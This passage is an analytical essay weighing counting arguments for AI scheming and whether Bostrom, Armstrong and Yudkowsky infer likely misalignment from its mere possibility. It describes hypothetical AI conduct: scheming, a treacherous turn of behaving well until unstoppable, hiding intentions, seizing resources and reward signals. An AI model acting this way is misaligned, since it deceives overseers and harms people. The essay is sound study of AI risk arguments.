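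They quantify this with an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. There are 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer the remaining problems, right or wrong, has more than 430 million digits. The proportion of those ways that get even half the problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. By the parody's logic, the network had essentially no chance of learning to add, but it did learn.

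Neural networks can represent bad solutions that ordinary training doesn't reach. Belrose and Pope support this with work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. In one test with two possible answers, these "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but got less than 53% of new examples right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such bad solutions but reached a solution that got 98.5% right.

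This is strong evidence against inferring "we will probably get one" from "there are more of them", but weaker evidence that AI systems will have good goals. The experiments tested networks on new examples of the same task, where a correct answer was easy to define. Two systems with different goals may give identical answers throughout training and behave differently only when one gets an opportunity that never arose in training.

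Another objection is that overfitting was once a serious problem and became rare because researchers worked hard to find methods that avoid it. If so, its rarity today shows that engineers can solve this kind of problem, but not that the worry was unfounded. The comparable question about AI goals is whether developers already have methods that work.

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he found a looser version of his argument more convincing. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up scheming, so without a further reason to think training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. They answered that one could say the same about overfitting. That is true, but the looser argument concludes only that scheming deserves "substantial weight", which might mean 10% or 20%, and an engineer in the early days of neural networks who gave overfitting that much weight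 would not have been foolish. Belrose and Pope estimate the probability of scheming that emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the counting argument can't justify such a low number by itself, any more than the counting argument could justify a high one. Their estimate has to rest on their other arguments, such as their claim that the known biases of neural network training work against scheming.

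### Hubinger's reply

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who takes the danger of deceptive AI seriously, replied that the essay's mathematics was unsound. He thinks the parody fails because Belrose and Pope count functions, meaning complete lists that match each question to an answer, when they should count the programs, or a network's parameter settings, that produce those answers.

He explained the mistake with data points that lie along a straight line. Many different programs draw that line, because one can take the shortest and add any amount of useless code without changing what it does. It is therefore wrong to say that there is only one way to learn the line but countless ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

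As an invented example, suppose a program is 100 bits long, specifying the line takes 20 bits, storing the points one by one takes 60, and the remaining bits can be anything. Then 2⁸⁰ programs draw the line and 2⁴⁰ memorise the points, whatever they do elsewhere, so about a trillion times as many programs draw the line. If we count programs, then, we should expect simple general rules to usually beat memorisation, which is what happens in practice. If this is the right way to count, the failure of the overfitting argument is no reason to distrust a properly constructed counting argument about scheming.

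Hubinger seems to be right about where the parody goes wrong, but this helps the original argument less than it might appear to. Critics answered that the versions of the counting argument they had seen did seem to count behaviours. In one talk, Hubinger had spoken as though there were only one way for a model to be a "saint", which would make no sense if he were counting parameter settings. He replied that he had simplified for the talk and had always meant parameters. Belrose agreed that the argument for overfitting is unsound, which was the point of the parody, but thought that counting parameters, programs or circuits gave even weaker support for scheming.

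Hubinger also said that he would be happy to run a counting argument over the actual parameters of neural networks, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively. Since both sides agree that counting functions is a mistake, this is a large concession if the argument is meant to give a probability.

### Where the dispute stands

The argument has since moved from counting to simplicity. A reviewer on LessWrong grudgingly but highly praised Belrose and Pope's essay for its comparison with overfitting, then lowered their score from +9 to +1 after another commenter argued that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing. There are many more ways to finish the sentence "the goal is" than with the single word "helpfulness". A design that completes the sentence with whatever happens to be in the computer's memory is also shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. Because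 the shorter design leaves more bits free, there are more versions of it.

The same commenter qualified this by saying that a sufficiently capable AI that understands its situation might give the right answers in training whatever its goals are, so every goal would be compatible with a good score. But the commenter agreed that if such scheming is unrealistic for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom.

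A sceptic in the thread asked what counting possibilities adds once people weight them by probability. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, one can be very confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time, even though almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong. A defender of the argument replied that every probability calculation needs some way of weighting the possibilities, and that under every reasonable weighting they could think of, most goals still differ from human values. The sceptic then asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out the many things neural networks do successfully, such as following instructions in languages other than those used to teach them to do so.

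The sceptic's best example was an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games, the problem went away. The AI could have learned any of a vast number of strange rules that fit the altered games, so this is good evidence that training is nothing like a random draw. But the first result shows that a system can learn the wrong goal while doing perfectly well in training, and the researchers could fix it only because they knew what the AI had learned.

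A similar point came up in the 2026 discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. One commenter argued that Bertrand's paradox doesn't help the optimists, because friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of the total under almost any way of dividing up the possibilities. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", open to the same objections, and gave an example from biology. Hardly any of the sets of DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, since most would produce blobs of brain. Yet natural selection readily produces intelligent animals with legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that selects as reliably for AI that doesn't kill people.

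The author nevertheless accepts counting arguments as some evidence, a more moderate position than Belrose and Pope's, but thinks they should count for less the further they are from how developers train AI. This seems right. A long list of bad outcomes is a reason to ask what would prevent them. If nobody can answer, confident optimism is harder to justify, but if someone can, we can't judge how good the answer is from the list alone.

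The commenter who defended counting agreed that the chance of a friendly superintelligence depends mostly on training. Using made-up numbers for illustration, they gave a randomly chosen superintelligent network about a one in 10 to the power 9,999 chance of being friendly. The chance rose to around 20% after initial training on human data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. The effects of training are disputed, however. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current methods to produce alien goals, while *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that their arguments "aren't rooted in evidence".

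## Do Bostrom's and Armstrong's texts move from possible to likely?

Bostrom's 2012 paper and Armstrong's longer defence of the thesis mostly argue only for the possibility claim. Bostrom goes further in his 2014 book, moving within about a page from saying that a superintelligence need not share human values to saying that it "could easily" have goals unlike ours. He gives a reason for the move, so he isn't simply inferring "likely" from "possible", but the reason is brief and fits today's AI poorly.

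### The wording of the 2012 paper

Bostrom words the thesis cautiously. His definition includes "in principle", and he describes each point on his graph of intelligence and goals as a "logically possible" agent. In a footnote, he adds that the thesis doesn't imply it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal or a human-respecting one, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

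In this footnote, Bostrom is most obviously responding to an optimist who thinks someone can simply build a friendly superintelligence because one is possible. He doesn't quite deny that alien goals are likely, but on his own account the thesis gives no information about how hard it would be to install any particular goal, whether kindness or making paperclips.

Bostrom also explains how people might predict a superintelligence's motives. If its designers are competent, it will have the goal they chose, so it helps to know who they are and what they want. If it is a digital copy of a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. The instrumental convergence thesis also gives some idea of the means it will use, whatever its final goals are. The first two methods would be useless to someone who thought of a superintelligence's goals as a random draw from all possible goals.

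Bostrom goes further than the thesis in two sentences of his paper. In the first, he says it would be "easier" to create an AI that counts sand or calculates pi than one with human-like values. The paper contains no real argument for this engineering claim, which he softens in the conclusion to "probably technically easier". Cooper points out that Bostrom is asserting a fairly strong relationship between intelligence and goals, though not a comforting one.

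In the second, Bostrom refers to "the independence of intelligence and final goals implied by the orthogonality thesis". Taken literally, this is the independence claim, which the thesis doesn't imply. But he uses the phrase in a concession, saying that despite this independence, predicting what a superintelligence will do may not be hopeless. Nothing later in the paper requires intelligence and goals to be uncorrelated. He seems to mean only that they are free to vary, and "independence" is a bad word for that.

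Bostrom concludes the paper by saying that we cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share values such as benevolence and humility, and that it would be dangerous to rely on its instrumental reasons to make it behave well. Someone who thought the overall risk from AI was tiny could agree with both points.

### What Bostrom changed in the book

Much of the paper became chapter 7 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The formal definition barely changed, but he now introduces intelligence and final goals as "independent variables", which sounds like a statistical claim. He immediately explains that any level of intelligence "could be combined" with any goal, which shows that he means the possibility claim, but a careless reader may remember only the earlier phrase.

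In chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaces the footnote about what the thesis doesn't imply with a note that refers readers to the 2012 paper and to Armstrong's. He still makes the point in chapter 12, where he argues at length that giving a machine human values would be very hard. But readers of chapter 7 no longer get a direct warning against drawing practical conclusions from the thesis.

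Bostrom does draw a related distinction just before this, between "could" and "would". He ends chapter 6, on how powerful a superintelligence might be, by remarking that someone with great powers might choose not to use them. He then turns to what a superintelligence would want. The orthogonality thesis can't settle that question, since it is itself a claim about what could be the case.

At the start of chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he has found the link between intelligence and final values to be "extremely loose". This is the closest he comes to asserting the independence claim, but chapter 7 doesn't establish it, because its arguments are only about which combinations of intelligence and final values are possible.

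### From "cannot blithely assume" to "could easily"

Chapter 8 begins with a short three-part argument. The first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody could stop it from shaping the future. It might have alien goals. Those goals would probably give it reasons to acquire resources and remove threats, including people.

The part about goals goes as follows:

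1. The orthogonality thesis suggests that we cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will necessarily share values such as benevolence.
2. A superintelligence that values only the digits of pi is "no less possible" than a benevolent one, and "in fact technically a lot easier" to build.
3. So unless someone makes "a special effort" to prevent it, the first machine of this kind may end up with a "random or reductionistic" goal.
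4. Taken with the other two parts of the argument, this indicates that the first superintelligence "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals", meaning goals unlike a human's.

The first step is only that benevolence is not guaranteed, which follows from the thesis. The second adds a premise about engineering, with "a lot" in place of the 2012 conclusion's "probably". The third depends on that premise, which allows "may" to mean that there is a real chance of a strange goal if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. Without the premise, "may" could only mean that nobody can rule out such a goal.

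In the fourth step, Bostrom drops this condition and uses a stronger expression, "could easily", which people normally use to talk about likelihood. If a friend warns you that you could easily be run over on a certain road, they mean the danger is substantial, not just that accidents are possible. How likely a strange goal is depends heavily on whether developers make the special effort and whether it works, and Bostrom hasn't yet discussed either.

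He also changes which goals he is talking about. A machine whose only final goal was to obey its operators would have a goal unlike any human's, but it would be nothing like a pi calculator. "Non-anthropomorphic" goals are therefore more likely than "random or reductionistic" ones, but not always as alarming.

Bostrom hedges the argument as a whole. He offers the "outlines" of an argument for fearing that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome", and admits that it has "loose ends", including whether a project could give its machine satisfactory values. But he drops the word "plausible" when he opens chapter 9 by asking what to do if catastrophe is "the default outcome".

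If "default" means what happens when nobody takes precautions, catastrophe could be the default outcome and still be unlikely, because people may well take them. But Brundage (2015), in a review of the book for the journal *Futures*, summarised Bostrom as arguing that the default outcome is "likely to be catastrophic". Bostrom doesn't say "likely" in his opening statement of the argument, but it is a natural way to read "could easily".

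### Danaher's reconstruction

John Danaher, an academic who writes about the philosophy of technology, discussed the book in a series of blog posts. In the first, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (Danaher, 2014), he points out that Bostrom says only that a machine "could be" programmed with stable, overriding final goals. In a later post, Danaher sets out the argument of chapter 8 in roughly these steps:

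1. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage and shape the future of all life that originated on Earth.
2. Almost any level of intelligence is consistent with almost any final goal.
3. A superintelligence is likely to pursue certain means to its goals, including acquiring resources without limit.
4. Therefore, the first superintelligence may have the power to shape the future, could easily have goals unlike a human's, and would likely have reasons to acquire resources without limit.
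5. Humans consist of useful resources and depend on many others.
6. Therefore, the first superintelligence could have the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

Danaher's version of the argument moves directly from possible to likely between its second and fourth steps, where "is consistent with" becomes "could easily have". Nothing in the first three steps justifies "easily", because Danaher leaves out the premise that simple goals are easier to build.

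The sixth step returns to "could", which is weak enough to follow without "easily". But Danaher then treats this step as essentially the same as the claim that the first superintelligence could pose a "significant" existential risk, which sounds like more than a mere possibility.

Claims about what could happen don't establish how likely it is. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that the first superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, a 5% chance that it then has alien goals, and a 90% chance that these lead it to take resources humans need. The chance of all three is 2.25%. If the chance of alien goals is 50% instead, they are still only "possible", but the total rises to 22.5%.

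Danaher then considers the objection that developers would test an AI before releasing it. Bostrom answers with the "treacherous turn", in which a clever enough unfriendly AI would behave well until it was too strong to stop. Danaher finds this superficially plausible but worries that it seems to imply that no amount of evidence could rule out a future betrayal, and even that someone might already have built a dangerous AI that is hiding its abilities.

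Bostrom's treacherous turn argument doesn't show that unfriendly AI is likely either. If friendly and unfriendly AIs are equally certain to pass a test, then passing it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of which kind they have. Whether someone began with a 1% or a 60% chance that the AI was unfriendly, they should keep that estimate. The argument is a reason to find good behaviour less reassuring, but it isn't evidence that the AI has bad goals.

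### Belrose's accusation and the reply

In a 2024 LessWrong discussion, Belrose said that, on the most straightforward reading, chapters 7 and 8 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contain "a possibility-therefore-probability fallacy", and that Bostrom himself seemed to be making a motte-and-bailey argument. Belrose called this "pretty damning" because the book had changed many people's careers, including Belrose's own.

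A commenter replied by quoting the passage about pi and separating two points in it. The first is that, given the orthogonality thesis, we can't blithely assume that things will be fine. The second is that simple goals seem technically easier to build, which might make random goals more likely. The commenter thought the second point was wrong. They hadn't looked up Bostrom's arguments for it, but expected them to be weak and easily defeated, at least with hindsight. Still, they thought Bostrom was trying to avoid the fallacy Belrose described. They added that Bostrom should have explicitly warned readers against it and was partly to blame for likely misreadings.

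The commenter is right about the passage they quoted. It includes a premise about engineering, and if that premise is weak, the right response is to dispute it. Belrose's complaint applies better to Bostrom's summary two paragraphs later, where he says "could easily" and no longer mentions special effort. Someone who read only the summary and the definition of the thesis would see the inference that Belrose objects to.

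Belrose's suspicion that such a weak thesis would be of little other use to Bostrom also seems wrong. Bostrom uses the same idea elsewhere in chapter 8 without drawing any conclusion about probability. He imagines a machine whose final goal is to make us happy and which does so by putting electrodes in our brains. A reader might object that a superintelligence would know we didn't mean this. Bostrom answers that it might well know, but would care about what we meant only as a means to its own goal.

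### Are simple goals easier to build?

Bostrom defends the premise, but only in a few sentences of chapter 7. He says it is easy to write a program that measures how many digits of pi a computer has calculated and stored, but very difficult to write one that reliably measures human flourishing or global justice. He adds that a meaningless, simple goal is also easier for an AI to learn. A programmer who wanted a working AI as quickly as possible, and didn't much care what it did, would therefore choose a goal of this kind.

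Even if all this is true, the easier option isn't necessarily the more likely one. A house is easier to build without a roof, but almost nobody builds one that way, because people want roofs. Bostrom's conclusion is about a programmer who doesn't care what the machine does, and he doesn't estimate how common such programmers will be among those who build superintelligence.

Bostrom doesn't treat all the goals that people write down as equally likely. In chapter 12 of *Superintelligence*, he imagines an AI whose goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope, and asks what it would guess about the contents. He says the note is more likely to mention minimising injustice or maximising returns to shareholders than covering all lakes with plastic shopping bags. The same reasoning applies to the goals people try to give their machines.

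A bigger problem for the premise is that developers of today's leading AI systems don't write a final goal into the code. They train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then adjust it using examples of good answers, people's ratings and tasks that a computer can score. They can reward answers that people consider kind or honest without a program that measures human flourishing. Making a chatbot care only about pi would take deliberate work, because very little in its training would push it in that direction.

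Belrose has also criticized the book for mostly assuming that people would program an AI's values by hand. Another reader objected, correctly, that Bostrom discusses machines that learn values. Bostrom calls writing out human values in code "hopelessly out of reach", and his alternatives include artificial evolution, imitating the way children acquire values, and building an AI that gathers evidence about what its goal is. Belrose replied that the last of these was unlike language models and other systems that learn by imitating people. In any case, the premise in chapter 7 relies heavily on what is easy to code.

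The premise looks better if it is modified to say that developers often reward what they can measure, such as whether software passes its tests or whether a person likes an answer, and that these measures can differ from what they want. The coin experiment by Langosco and colleagues also supports Bostrom's remark about learning, since "go right" was a simple goal that happened to work in training.

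That experiment, however, counts against another of Bostrom's assumptions. He says that if an AI trained by reward has a final goal, it is to maximise its future reward. He therefore expects a sufficiently sophisticated one to seize control of the reward signal, which he calls "wireheading". But the AI in the experiment kept going right even when the coin, the source of its reward, was somewhere else.

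Goals like "go right" resemble what the developers wanted closely enough to succeed in training, so they aren't random draws from all possible goals. How dangerous they are depends on what happens when the learned goal and the intended one require different actions. The modified premise therefore gives some support to the likelihood claim, but little to the idea that the first superintelligence may be obsessed with pi.

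### Is the book a motte-and-bailey?

Bostrom's book meets two of the four conditions for a fair charge of motte-and-bailey. He relies on a claim stronger than possibility when he writes "could easily", and the modest and bold versions of the claim appear in the same text.

When challenged, though, Bostrom defends the stronger claim rather than retreating to the modest one. To the objection that no project would be reckless enough to release a dangerous AI, he replies that the danger is real even for careful projects, not that he was only saying what was possible. His argument relies partly on the treacherous turn and partly on "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the wording of its goal in a way that its makers would hate. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If its makers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it might stimulate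 the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

These examples also separately support the bold claim, since they don't depend on anyone choosing a random goal. Bostrom argues that it is much easier to convince oneself that a goal is safe than to find one that is. The examples are imaginary, and he doesn't estimate how often such failures would happen, so they don't show that catastrophe is likely. But they are reasons to expect trouble even when developers make a special effort. The fairest criticism of the opening argument is that Bostrom summarises it in stronger words than he has justified at that point.

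In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said one of his aims for the book was to draw attention to the idea that success in AI research "could be associated with an existential risk that should be taken seriously". This is milder than the wording of chapter 8. But the interviewer had asked what responses he wanted from readers, so his answer neither defends the step about goals nor retreats from it.

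### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a restricted version of Bostrom's thesis. He had posted a draft online with a note saying he wanted to challenge the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. He wrote that the paper would succeed if it forced people with this view to argue for it instead of assuming it. Some academics do argue for it, including András Kornai, whom Armstrong cites. Kornai starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being.

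Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to intelligence, such as Bostrom's example of a desire to be stupid. He also says he won't try to show that goals and intelligence "vary freely" as an agent changes. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal isn't unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence.

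He argues for this in three stages:

1. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal one plugs into it. Nobody could build AIXI, but one can imagine an AIXI-like agent designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the imaginary designer could succeed, such a machine is possible.
2. He then turns to AI at the human level. If people can build it at all, he expects that they could give it the goals of any human who has ever lived, from a saint to a serial killer. They could extend the range by adding a component that monitors the rest of the system and punishes it for failing to pursue some other goal, like a gunman giving orders to a hostage.
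3. For superhuman AI, he imagines an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with any goal could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the best one. The combined system would be a superintelligence with that goal.

All three stages are about what a sufficiently determined or powerful builder could make. They don't show what ordinary developers will make, as Armstrong acknowledges. He writes that a specific team will build the first AIs, using specific methods that will probably aim at "a narrow target in the space of goals". For AI designers, he says, the relevance of the thesis is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. This disclaimer is clearer than any in Bostrom's paper or the two central chapters of his book. Since Armstrong neither asserts the likelihood claim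 nor relies on it, the motte-and-bailey charge fails at the first condition.

Armstrong is less careful about the independence claim. He opens the paper with a list of famous scientists, including the humanitarian Charles Darwin, the vindictive Isaac Newton and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became a terrorist. He says these examples hint that high intelligence doesn't strongly affect scientists' ethics, and that the two vary independently "to some extent". This is a statistical claim about real people, and a few hand-picked names are poor evidence for it. One example of each is enough to show that brilliant people can be good or bad, but showing that intelligence makes little difference would require comparing them with people who aren't brilliant.

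### "Extremely little constraint"

Armstrong defends what he calls a still weaker thesis about agents that humans could build, that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on what final goals such an agent could have. Cooper thinks Armstrong meant that very few combinations of high intelligence and goals are impossible. But to Cooper, the phrase more naturally suggests that a highly intelligent agent is almost equally likely to have any set of goals.

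The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes called this unfair in the comments, saying that anyone who reads the phrase that way doesn't know what "constraint" means. Cooper answered that this hardly matters if the misreading affects people's decisions.

Byrnes is right about the word. The rules of chess put little constraint on White's first move, since they allow 20, but most games between strong players begin with one of about four. Armstrong's sentence supports the same reading, because it is about the goals an agent "could have". Cooper's reply is about what readers take away, and a phrase can mislead them even if its author used it correctly.

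Cooper has a better case against the paper's conclusion. Armstrong writes that there are "no shortcuts" to learning an agent's goals, and that we "cannot rely on" an agent being moral just because it is superintelligent. His arguments support the second statement if "rely on" means "be certain". But people rely on many things that aren't certain, such as economic and social patterns. Armstrong hasn't ruled out that intelligent machines would usually turn out to be decent, in which case a machine's intelligence would be an imperfect but useful clue to its goals, and therefore a kind of shortcut.

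### The argument against convergence

The same gap appears in Armstrong's argument against what he calls the convergence thesis, that *all* superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. For the thesis to be true, nearly all designers with some other goal would have to fail, even if they knew about this tendency and did everything they could to prevent it. Armstrong considers that very unlikely.

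Cooper objects that the convergence thesis is needlessly strong. Suppose 95 of every 100 superintelligences ended up with humane goals and the other five with various strange ones. The convergence thesis would be false, but intelligence and humane goals would still be related in practice. Cooper says that Armstrong argues only against the convergence thesis. That is slightly unfair, because Armstrong also considers a weaker view, that no superintelligence we design could have certain large categories of goals, though he admits that his argument works less well against it.

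If anything, the argument about determined designers is mildly encouraging. It assumes that people who try hard enough can give a superintelligence the goals they want and keep those goals from drifting, so designers with humane aims should be able to do the same. Armstrong briefly raises a more worrying possibility. He asks why machines would converge on a few goals if designers can't get the goals they aim for, since accidents and faulty implementation might produce a much wider range. Answering this would require estimating how often such failures happen and how far the resulting goals stray from the intended ones, which he doesn't attempt.

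## Do Yudkowsky's texts make the move, and is the strong form a forecast?

Critics looking for the move from "possible" to "likely" in Yudkowsky's writing have singled out a four-step argument that he put to the economist Bryan Caplan in March 2016. Caplan had challenged people who lose sleep over one possible catastrophe to explain why the others don't keep them awake, and had listed unfriendly AI among several disasters he thought unlikely. Yudkowsky (2016) answered on Caplan's blog by asking which of these statements Caplan denied:

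1. Intelligence can serve any compact goal, and AIs are "not automatically nice". Moral internalism, roughly the view that anyone who understands what is right must feel moved to do it, is false.
2. An AI doesn't need to hate you to hurt you. A paperclip maximiser could use your atoms for paperclips, and it would want to improve itself, gain control of resources and hide its intentions until it was almost certain to win.
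3. In scenarios that seem more plausible than not, there is a possibility that AIs will become much more capable very quickly, or end up far more capable than anyone else.
4. Together, these statements imply that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) won't be nice automatically, it does harmful things "by default", and there will be ways for it to become very intelligent and powerful.

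In the comments on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, the reader who retold Garfinkel's comparison with cars said that this argument does not work. In their view, it shows only that AI will not necessarily be aligned, meaning that it has the goals its makers intend. AI could still be easy to align, and developers could be certain to align it because they don't want to die. Another reader pointed out that the quotation stopped too early, because soon after the fourth step Yudkowsky says there are "further reasons" why the problem might be hard to solve. The first reader replied that they hadn't seen that.

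Yudkowsky gives further reasons by comparing AI safety to rocketry, space probes and cryptography. The hard part of launching a rocket is stopping it from exploding, because the stresses are much greater than those on a bridge, and he expects superhuman intelligence to put a similar strain on methods that work for weaker systems. A probe bound for Neptune has to work the first time, since nobody can send it a software patch if the antenna has failed. Cryptography is hard because clever opponents search for flaws, and an AI whose goals had gone wrong might search for flaws in its makers' safety measures. He also complains that people trying to build AGI were taking less care than engineers take over an ordinary bridge.

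The objector was therefore wrong to treat the four steps as Yudkowsky's whole case. The comparisons are only analogies, and the complaint describes developers in 2016, but each is a reason to doubt that alignment will be easy, and none merely restates the orthogonality thesis.

### What "by default" adds

The four steps still contain a gap, which the further reasons only partly fill. The first three are about what AI can be like, what a machine with a goal like making paperclips would do, and how powerful AI might become, but not which goals an AI will have. In the fourth, Yudkowsky says that AGI does harmful things "by default".

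Readers of *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* disagreed about what this phrase means. One took it to mean what happens if people carry on as usual, with no concerted effort to deal with the risk. Another called it "murky", because carrying on as usual might mean building AI as a set of limited services, as the researcher Eric Drexler expects, and that could be fairly safe. A third thought it meant that a random AI is probably not aligned.

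On any of these readings, Yudkowsky asserts more than the possibility claim. The most charitable reading is that AI will probably do harm unless people make a special effort to prevent it. This is a conditional version of the likelihood claim, and it doesn't follow from the first three steps without a premise about the goals AI ends up with when nobody takes special care. The reader who spoke of a random AI supplied such a premise, but the counting argument relies on the same one, and its problems apply here too.

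Yudkowsky offers the further reasons mainly to show that the problem is hard to solve, which assumes there is a problem. The comparison with cryptography comes closest to showing that harmful goals are likely. He adds that people may choose a goal that seems to imply what they want, without seeing what would best satisfy that goal. If this usually happens, AI would tend to have harmful goals even when its makers meant well, but he doesn't try to show how often it happens.

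By the end of the piece, he is making an explicit forecast. If nothing changes, he writes, the "straightforward extrapolation" is that self-replicating probes will spread out from where the Earth used to be and convert every galaxy they can reach into something of insignificant value. He says this could be wrong if people start to treat the issue very differently, if he is mistaken about moral internalism, if the problem is far easier than it looks, if safety methods for weaker systems work surprisingly well on superhuman ones, or if something else surprising happens.

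Moral internalism is the only item on this list that concerns the orthogonality thesis. So by Yudkowsky's own account, the forecast could be wrong even if the thesis is true.

### Caplan's missing premise

Caplan (2016) noticed the gap almost at once, six years before Cooper did. He accepted the first step, that AIs are not automatically nice, and the second step too. But he called the first a "flimsy reason to worry", since no creature or group is automatically nice, least of all humanity. He said that for the conclusion to follow, Yudkowsky would have to replace the first step with something like "AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice."

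Caplan's replacement is the likelihood claim. He found it plausible only because he expected many governments to build nasty AIs on purpose, which he thought no scarier than the nasty governments we already have. He also rejected the third step "in spirit". He said there is literally a "possibility" of Yudkowsky's scenarios in every scenario, and he wished Yudkowsky had given a probability and a time frame.

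Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had overlooked accidents. One noted that every large computer program has had bugs. This reader had repaired bugs that corrupted files and hard drives, but always began with some form of restarting the machine and restoring a backup, which can't be done for the universe. That is a much better reason to expect trouble than the orthogonality thesis, because it is based on how software actually behaves. Another reader gave each of Yudkowsky's four statements a 50% chance, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded that we've "probably got nothing to worry about", even though a 6% chance of the end of the world is worth worrying about.

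Yudkowsky replied to Caplan in the comments the next day. He agreed that "possibility" doesn't mean anything and that "only probabilities matter", rather than falling back on the modest claim. He then asked which of three things Caplan believed: that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't be dangerous even if it were smarter than us, that AIs like that would never become much smarter than humans, or that AIs as un-nice as a paperclip maximiser were improbable unless governments made them deliberately.

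The third option is the point in dispute, but Yudkowsky only asked about it. He gave no probability that an AI would turn out like a paperclip maximiser, and no further argument that it would. The only rough number he gave was for timing, as he seemed to be planning for AGI in 8 to 40 years. A reader of *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* later regretted that Caplan hadn't answered the question.

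The exchange isn't a motte-and-bailey because Yudkowsky doesn't retreat. He asserts the bold claim, and when Caplan says that the modest one isn't enough, Yudkowsky agrees. He can fairly be accused of writing "imply" in the fourth step when the first three steps don't imply it.

### A space of possible minds

Yudkowsky is much more careful in the Arbital article on the thesis, which contains his fullest definition. He calls it there "a statement about computer science", concerning the space of all possible mind designs. It has the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that...", so one example makes it true of a given goal. It isn't meant to hold for every kind of AI. For instance, AIXI-tl, a version of the ideal agent AIXI with limits on its computing time and program length, can only care about its sensory input, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to make it care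 about creating large diamonds in the outside world.

Arbital contrasts the thesis with "inevitablist" views, on which the designer's choices hardly matter. One such view is that every AI will end up caring only about its own survival. Another is that an AI built to make paperclips would think about this goal, find it stupid and decide to value all sapient life.

According to the article, the reason to discuss the thesis at all is that two propositions important for policy depend on it:

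- It is possible to build a nice AI.
- It is possible to fail when trying to build a nice AI, and in that case the AI will not automatically decide to be nice instead.

The first proposition is good news, though people who think of the thesis purely as an argument for doom tend to forget it. The second is a warning. Neither is a forecast, because both would be true whether developers failed once in a thousand attempts or 999 times.

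One of the draft notes at the end of the article defines "implementation dependence", the claim that the methods available to humans are varied enough to produce both aligned and unaligned AI. This is stronger than a claim about all possible minds because it is restricted to what people could actually do. But it still means only that both results are possible.

The article's first argument for the thesis is the easiest to mistake for a forecast. It starts from all the minds that could be described in a million bits, that is, a million ones and zeros. There are 2^1,000,000 such descriptions, so the claim "some mind has property P" has that many chances to be true, and "no mind has property P" has that many chances to be false.

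This doesn't establish what proportion of minds have the property. Suppose only one description in 2^999,990 is of a mind that wants paperclips. There would still be 2^10, or 1,024, such minds, so "some mind wants paperclips" would be true, but nobody drawing minds at random could expect to find one. The same sentence would also be true if half of the minds wanted paperclips. Arbital's argument therefore can't supply the base rate that a counting argument needs.

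The argument from the number of possible minds doesn't quite prove even that the minds in question exist. A commenter on the article compared it to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers, when in fact none does. The article concedes that the argument is "exceptionally generic" and would work equally well for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. A sceptic could accept that such minds are possible and still expect them to be weak, defective, hard to specify or unlikely to occur in the real world. For that sceptic, the article says, the argument supports at best an "Ultraweak" version of the thesis. Yudkowsky keeps the argument because it unsettles people who ask what "AI" will want, as though AI were a single foreign tribe.

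The commenter who brought up prime numbers also made a version of the motte-and-bailey charge. They worried that the thesis is "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when people draw conclusions from it, and that the person using it may not notice the switch. Their example was an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Defenders of the thesis say that such circular preferences don't count as goals. But if defenders can keep excluding awkward cases, the thesis risks becoming the empty claim that powerful agents can have whatever goals powerful agents can have.

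The reply was that every argument that depends on the thesis still works without the circular cases, since a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser should both still be possible. This seems right, because the two policy propositions require only that a superintelligence could have one good goal and one bad one, even if thousands of stranger goals are impossible.

### Aliens who pay for paperclips

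Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that since making paperclips is a manageable task, at least one possible agent has it as a goal. The strong form adds that "the agent is as tractable as the goal", meaning it need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient", or have any odd blind spots when it thinks about itself.

To test this, the article imagines that aliens come to Earth and credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble thinking about how to earn the money. We would need to answer two questions:

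- How many paperclips would result from a given plan?
- How can we find a plan for which that number is high?

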